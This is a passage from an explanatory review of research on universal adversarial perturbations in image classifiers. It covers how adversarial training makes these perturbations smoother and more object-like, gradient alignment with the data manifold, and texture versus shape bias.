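| Low-cost hardening | 48.4% | 28.3% | Some structure |
| Full hardening | 49.5% | 42.0% | Little structure |

The better the network resists the UAP, the less structure the UAP has. The CIFAR-10 networks showed the same trend. One interpretation is that hardening removes the network's sensitivity to textures, so the optimisation produces only noise.

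But a perturbation from a failed attack may look noisy regardless of why the attack failed. In a separate test, the researchers attacked one ordinary CIFAR-10 network with several optimisers. Plain gradient steps produced a noisy perturbation that left the network with 42.6% accuracy. Two methods that rescale the gradient produced perturbations with geometric structure and checkerboards, which left it with 13% to 14%. Since the network was the same, the difference in structure came from the attack. Park and colleagues likewise saw nothing recognisable in targeted UAPs that failed to make the network predict the target class.

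Mummadi and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the success rate instead of the budget. For each network, they searched for the smallest UAP that caused errors on 75% of pictures. They also used a different method to make their networks robust, called shared adversarial training. It divides each batch into groups and computes one perturbation per group, so the network trains against something between a single-image perturbation and a UAP.

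Their UAPs showed the opposite trend from those of Shafahi and colleagues. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the smallest successful UAP looked like high-frequency noise. As the training became stronger, the UAPs became more structured and eventually object-like. By then they were no longer faint, and some hid the cat in a test picture so well that a person could not have recognised it.

The two studies are compatible if a hardened network responds only to large, coherent structures. A budget of 10 levels would then be too small for an effective pattern, and the optimisation would return something close to noise. A larger budget would make an effective pattern possible. Shafahi and colleagues found some evidence for this in their own networks. When they allowed large single-image perturbations, the altered images for the hardened network showed clear characteristics of another class, while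 those for the ordinary network mostly looked like the original picture with noise.

Size alone doesn't produce the structure, however. On a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes, Mummadi and colleagues compared shared training with ordinary adversarial training, which uses a separate perturbation for each picture:

| Training (largest change per pixel) | Clean accuracy | Smallest UAP causing 75% errors |
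|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.6% | 8.4 levels |
| Shared (2 levels) | 77.4% | 14.9 levels |
| Shared (10 levels) | 72.7% | 25.6 levels |
| Shared (18 levels) | 67.0% | 30.1 levels |
| Single-image adversarial (18 levels) | 58.5% | 30.6 levels |

The last two networks need UAPs of almost the same size. But the UAPs for networks hardened with single-image perturbations are described as resembling high-frequency noise, while those for networks with shared training are described as becoming much smoother as the training perturbations grow. The type of training therefore seems to affect the pattern, although the two networks' accuracies also differ by more than eight percentage points.

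Their explanation is that a perturbation can either add features of another class or weaken features of the picture, for instance by blurring an edge. A UAP can't weaken features, just as it can't produce the masking effect that Menn and colleagues found, so it has to add stronger features of something else.

The clearest example is an attack on segmentation networks, which label every pixel of a street scene. The attack tried to make them output the labels of one fixed target scene. The smallest successful UAP changed pixels by about 20 brightness levels for the ordinary network, 63 for the one with ordinary adversarial training and 112 for the one with shared training. The 112-level UAP clearly shows patterns of the target scene, but it partly replaces the picture, since 112 levels is almost half the brightness range. It is therefore good evidence that the network uses features a person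 can see after shared training, but much weaker evidence about why faint UAPs for ordinary networks contain shapes.

Hardening also made the errors less concentrated in one class. With an untargeted UAP added, the ordinary ImageNet network put almost every picture in the same class, while the hardened networks' errors were spread over many classes. All the UAPs caused errors on about 75% of pictures, so the difference isn't due to attack success. Apparently the ordinary network has a direction that raises one class's score on nearly any photograph, and hardening removes it.

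Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured a network's margins at different frequencies, and their result suggests why UAPs become smoother after adversarial training. The training increased margins at all frequencies, but most at high ones. This is surprising because the perturbations used during training on CIFAR-10 had hardly any high-frequency energy. Small changes to the training images along some directions had made the network less sensitive along others. An attack can then fool the network more efficiently with coarse patterns than with fine textures.

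### Why gradients of robust networks resemble objects

The gradient of an ordinary network's class score usually looks like noise to a person. In networks trained to resist adversarial examples, the gradient often shows recognisable parts of the object. Attacks follow gradients, so the reason for this difference may also explain the object-like UAPs.

In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas and Bordt (2023) propose a condition based on the data manifold, the small part of image space that contains realistic pictures. A network meets this condition, called off-manifold robustness, if it responds less to changes that lead away from realistic pictures than to changes that lead from one realistic picture to another. They prove that the gradients of such a network lie approximately on the manifold, so they look like realistic changes to a picture.

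A two-pixel example shows how robust training could produce this. Suppose both pixels are equal in every real picture, so that pictures have the form (a, a), and the sign of a decides the class. Linear classifiers with weights (3, 1) and (2, 2) both give each picture the score 4a, so they are equally accurate. Adding (1, −1), a change that never occurs between real pictures, raises the first classifier's score by 2 and leaves the second's unchanged.

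The strongest perturbation of length 1 changes a linear score by the length of the weight vector, which is √10 (about 3.16) for (3, 1) and √8 (about 2.83) for (2, 2). Training that penalises the worst-case change therefore favours (2, 2). The gradient of that classifier has two equal values, so it is a possible picture, unlike the gradient of (3, 1). In this example, reducing the response to unrealistic changes doesn't lower accuracy, so robust training does this first.

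Further pressure has to reduce the response to realistic changes as well, and accuracy then suffers. Srinivas and Bordt accordingly distinguish weak robustness, robustness that matches the best possible classifier, and excessive robustness. They tested three ways of making networks robust:

- a penalty on the length of the gradient
- randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and combines the answers
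- adversarial training

To avoid judging resemblance by eye, researchers compared each network's gradients with those of generative models, which learn what realistic pictures look like. Networks with more off-manifold robustness tended to have gradients more similar to those of the generative models.

Ordinary training does little to constrain how a network responds to unrealistic changes, so an attack can exploit such changes. This may be why UAPs for ordinary networks can contain textures that photographs lack. By the same argument, UAPs for hardened networks should be smoother and look more like objects, which is consistent with the results of shared training.

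Networks hardened with single-image perturbations should have recognisable gradients, yet the UAPs reported earlier for such networks on the ImageNet subset looked like high-frequency noise. The training may have left the networks only weakly robust. Mummadi and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary network for 30 epochs, using perturbations of up to 26 levels. Shafahi and colleagues point out that no ImageNet network at the time could resist untargeted single-image perturbations of even 10 levels. Alternatively, recognisable gradients for single images may not always add up to a recognisable UAP. Measuring both the gradients and the UAPs on the same networks would distinguish these explanations.

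### Preferences for texture and shape

Many UAPs are textures, so they may work because networks classify pictures by texture. An influential experiment from 2019 found that ImageNet networks often classify by texture when an image's texture and shape indicate different classes. Researchers can reduce this reliance on texture by training on Stylized ImageNet, in which a program gives each photograph the texture of an unrelated painting but keeps its shapes. The texture no longer predicts the class, so the network has to rely more on shape.

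*Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020) compares ResNet-50s trained on ordinary photographs, stylised ones or both. Under a single-image attack, the network trained on both kept more accuracy than the one trained only on ordinary photographs, at several attack strengths. This is consistent with the idea that reliance on texture makes a network easier to fool. But the network trained on both was also trained on more varied pictures, which might help even if it doesn't change the preference for shape. A control could repaint the photographs with textures that still predict the class, which would add variety without discouraging the use of texture.

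The effect also seems to run in the other direction, because adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to texture. The same paper finds that adversarially trained networks rely more on low frequencies and low-resolution information. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) also reports that this training strengthens the preference for shape, but it found that most individual hidden units had no strong preference for either shape or texture and detected simple low-level features. Units that detect textures were also often useful for recognising shapes. A network can therefore classify mainly by shape and still contain detectors that a texture would activate.

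Preferences for texture also complicate comparisons between architectures. *Robustifying Deep Vision Models Through Shape Sensitization* (2022) cites a finding that vision transformers rely less on texture than convolutional networks do. If transformers' perturbations have less fine detail, the cause could be the lack of ordinary convolutions, a weaker preference for texture, or both, and the lack of convolutions may itself weaken the preference. Ortega Caro and colleagues gave each square of a transformer its own weights, which is more informative than comparing a transformer with a ResNet, but they didn't measure whether this changed the preference for texture.

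*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes the premise that these networks depend mainly on texture. Even if it is right, textures could still fool them, because a texture can disrupt a network without being evidence for a class, as Gabor noise usually does. The convolution argument requires only that early layers amplify the texture enough to disrupt later ones.

The two accounts make different predictions for a network trained on stylised photographs. If UAPs look like textures because the network uses texture as evidence, this training should produce UAPs with more outlines and less texture. If the cause is that early filters amplify waves, the UAPs should change little as long as those filters stay the same. For a fair comparison, the networks should have the same design and similar accuracy. Each UAP should also be just large enough to reach the same fooling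 rate, because a pattern can look different when the attack fails or the perturbation is very large.
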